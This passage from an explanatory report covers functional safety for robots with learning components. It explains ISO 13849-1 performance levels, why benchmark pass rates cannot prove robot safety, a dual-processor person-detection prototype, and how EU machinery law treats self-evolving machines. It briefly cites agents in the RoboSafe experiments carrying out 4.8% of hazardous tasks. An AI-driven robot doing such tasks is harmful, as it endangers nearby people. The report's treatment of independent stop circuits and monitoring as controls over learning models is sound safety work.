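| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act, whether or not anyone is near the robot at the time.

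### How a protective circuit reaches level d

Engineers can calculate a circuit's failure rate from the failure rates of its relays, switches and sensors, which are known from testing and long use. A complete stop circuit that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average has 3.8 dangerous failures per million hours, which is only level b.

Adding a second circuit, or channel, helps a great deal if each one checks the other. Say the checks detect 90% of dangerous faults and the machine then stops for repair. To lose the protective function, the robot must have an undetected fault in one channel and then a fault in the other. Over a 20-year life, this happens at an average rate of:

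0.38 per million hours × 3.8 per million hours × 175,200 hours = 0.25 per million hours

If another 2% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, they add 0.08 per million hours, bringing the total to 0.33. That is level d, even though neither channel is better than level b by itself.

ISO 13849-1 also sorts circuits by structure into categories, which are unrelated to stop categories 0, 1 and 2. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the protective function, and the system must detect such faults wherever reasonably practicable. The pair of channels above is a typical Category 3 structure.

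The calculation covers random hardware faults. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead requires a controlled process in which engineers specify what the code must do, review it and test it against the specification. This is practical for a short program that compares a distance with a limit, but nobody can write an equally complete specification for every image a neural network might receive.

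### Why a benchmark score cannot replace it

The best safeguard in the *RoboSafe* experiments let agents carry out 4.8% of hazardous tasks. If a robot met one such hazard every hour, that would be 48,000 failures per million hours, whereas performance level d allows less than one. A better model would lower the figure, but proving that it met that limit would require an enormous benchmark.

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 independent trials without a harmful event. If the true probability of harm per trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest value of *p* that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

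*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A system with no harmful events in 1,000 trials could still have a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 100 robots each doing 50 similar tasks a day would have about 15 harmful events a day.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. To show a dangerous failure rate below one per million hours, the upper limit of level d, a robot needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years to reach that total, and 1,000 robots would take 125 days. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

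Even this assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs with the same pan on the same stove provide much weaker evidence. The result also applies only to the version tested. As *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, evidence for one robot body, set of tasks or configuration may no longer be valid after a material change.

A separate protective circuit avoids most of this work, much as runtime assurance does for a complex controller. If the circuit can detect the hazard and stop the arm whatever the model commands, engineers need to prove the circuit's reliability rather than the model's.

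### A prototype with two processors

Ordinary safety sensors can detect that something has entered a zone, but not whether it is an authorised worker or an intruder. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses cameras and neural networks to tell the two apart. The prototype is designed to meet Category 3 and level d.

The language model works only at the design stage. Its prompt gives it the role of a senior functional-safety expert and has it interpret ISO 13849-1 for a particular workspace. It identifies quantities such as the maximum speed and the braking distance, which then go into a rule:

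distance to person ≥ *v* × *T* + 1.5 × *b*

Here *v* is the highest speed at which the robot and the person can approach each other, *T* is the delay between the camera image and the stop signal, and *b* is the robot's braking distance. Engineers are supposed to verify the result before the robot uses it.

This rule shows why they should. Suppose a wheeled robot can brake from 1.5 m/s in 0.375 m, and a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. With the longest delay in the tests, 58 milliseconds, the rule requires a distance of 0.74 m. But the person covers 0.8 m in the half second the robot takes to brake, so the robot would need 1.35 m.

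While the robot works, ordinary code applies the rule on two identical computer boards, each with its own processor, memory and power supply. Both boards analyse the camera images and produce a safety signal without waiting for each other. They also exchange heartbeat signals and measure each other's supply voltage. The robot makes a controlled stop if a person is in the inner zone and slows down if a person is further out.

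Huang and colleagues measured the delay over 10,000 processing cycles, in scenes that included a partly hidden worker and several people at once. The delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds. The longest was 58 milliseconds, but this is not a guaranteed limit. Even though none of the 10,000 cycles took longer, a longer delay could still occur as often as once in about 3,300 cycles, or once every two minutes at this processing speed. The software therefore commands an emergency stop if processing takes longer than a set time.

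They also introduced faults deliberately.

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The two-second sensor delay is there to prevent false alarms, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 3 m in that time. The other board has to monitor during the delay, as it does during a 40-second restart. This arrangement fits Category 3, which concerns single faults.

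Having two boards doesn't help if both make the same mistake. For example, the neural network may fail to recognise a crouching worker on both boards while their heartbeats and voltages remain normal. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the system missed people or its rate of dangerous failures per hour, and they don't claim certification. Their tests show a fast response to several single faults, which is necessary for level d but far from sufficient.

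The system's more ambitious checks are less ready for use. Detection of unusual objects had an average AUROC of 0.68, and detection of unusual behaviour 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. On one set of objects, the score was 0.45. These checks ran on a separate workstation, not on the two boards.

### What the robot standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2011 edition required level d and Category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. The February 2025 edition largely replaced this with a default level for each function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee. A protective stop, which a sensor can trigger, defaults to level d, which matches the prototype's target. An emergency stop defaults to only level c. Designers can choose a different level if they carry out a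 more extensive risk assessment, and robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only level b.

The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The standard's table of contents, published by ISO (2025), lists sections on setting the parameters of safety functions and on changing or adding parts, but none on machine learning. A manufacturer can put a learning planner above fixed safety functions, but the standard seems to offer no specific method for approving a safety function that learns.

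ISO 10218 also excludes airborne, service and consumer robots. ISO 13482 covers service robots. According to ISO, a new edition to replace the 2014 one was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

Existing safety standards leave a gap for robots that must balance. The British standards body BSI explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for machines that could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, according to ISO. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. The standard may therefore not be ready until mid-2028.

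ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A humanoid that helps in someone's kitchen would need another standard, such as ISO 13482. ISO's public summaries of the two drafts don't mention learning or software updates after approval.

### What EU law requires of a machine that learns

Standards are usually voluntary, but a machine sold in the European Union must comply with the law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces an earlier directive, under which the EU formally recognised the new ISO 10218 only in September 2026.

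The regulation contains several rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour":

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.
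- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep these records for one year. Logs of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five years.

Other rules apply whether or not a machine learns. A lost connection or a power cut must not create a hazard, and the machine must not start unexpectedly when power returns. It must also not drop anything it is holding, so a gripper that drops a hot pan when the power fails would be a legal problem.

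The European Union requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and can evolve. Software that cannot learn or evolve is exempt. A planner that learns where the cups are would therefore not need an outside assessment for that reason alone, as long as the safety functions stayed fixed.

The difficult case is a neural network that engineers train once and then leave unchanged, such as a person detector. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the testing company Intertek, argues that even a pre-trained model may count as self-evolving if its behaviour adapts during operation. The European Commission's guidance may settle the question. By November 2026, the Commission's expert group had approved four chapters, but the editors had not yet agreed on the part about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation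 (EU) 2023/1230*.

The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover foreseen software updates and any intended change in the machine's behaviour. A change the manufacturer did not foresee counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must have the machine's conformity assessed again.

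For example, an unplanned update that doubled an arm's speed might require a new protective device and changes to the safety controls, which would make it a substantial modification. A new language model that kept to the old speed limit might not count as one, even if it moved the robot closer to people. Much therefore depends on whether the original safety functions can still protect people when the planner is riskier.

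The Machinery Regulation may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances that come under certain other EU laws. In July 2026, the European Union stopped applying most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery, to avoid regulating the same machine twice. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. Their exact content will determine how much protection they provide, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation concerned with occupational risks.

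Drones come under aviation law instead, although the Machinery Regulation can still apply to machinery mounted on an aircraft. Under the EU's 2019 drone rules, low-risk flights need no prior authorisation. For flights in the next category, the operator generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and must apply for an updated authorisation after any significant change to the operation or its safety measures. Whether a new flight-planning model requires an update depends on whether it significantly changes either of these.

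Under the July 2026 amendment (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), the Commission must also take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. This requirement applies to future rules and does not itself limit what a drone may learn.

### Freeze the safety functions or reassess the whole robot?

The Machinery Regulation mainly supports fixing the limits of the safety functions and letting the rest of the robot learn. The main advantage is that the safety evidence stays valid when the learning parts change. If a stop circuit reaches level d, engineers don't have to repeat the calculation whenever someone replaces the language model.

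Retesting the whole robot after every update would be much harder. If 1,000 robots run day and night and receive a new model every month, they collect about 730,000 hours with each version before the next update changes the system again. Even a month without a harmful event would show only that the rate of such events was below about 4 per million hours, which isn't enough for level d.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues for assessing the whole system throughout its use. Components that each work correctly can still fail together if their assumptions don't match, and new hardware, a different task or a change in people's behaviour can increase the risk. A learning planner can also rely more often on an unchanged safety function. Suppose a camera-based stop misses one person in 100,000. If the planner relies on it once a day, it will miss someone about once every 274 years,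 but this rises to about once every 2.7 years if an updated planner relies on it 100 times a day.

The survey acknowledges that continuous assessment may detect a problem too late, and that operators may lack the information, time or authority to act. Waiting for injuries to reveal a bad update would be slow and unacceptable.

Counting protective stops works better because stops are far more common than injuries. If each of 100 robots makes one protective stop a day, the fleet makes 700 a week, and chance alone typically changes that number by about 26. An update that raised the number by 20%, or 140 stops, would stand out within a week. The operator could then restore the old model while the stop circuits were still preventing harm.

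The best arrangement is therefore to freeze the safety functions and monitor how often the learning parts rely on them. This works for hazards that a simple sensor can detect by measuring distance, speed, force or temperature. But a robot can gently set a plastic bag on a hot pan without exceeding any limit or triggering a stop. No test has shown a language model coming close to level d for hazards of this kind. Until one does, protection has to come from a simpler measure, such as a temperature sensor near the gripper or a rule that keeps the robot away from the stove.
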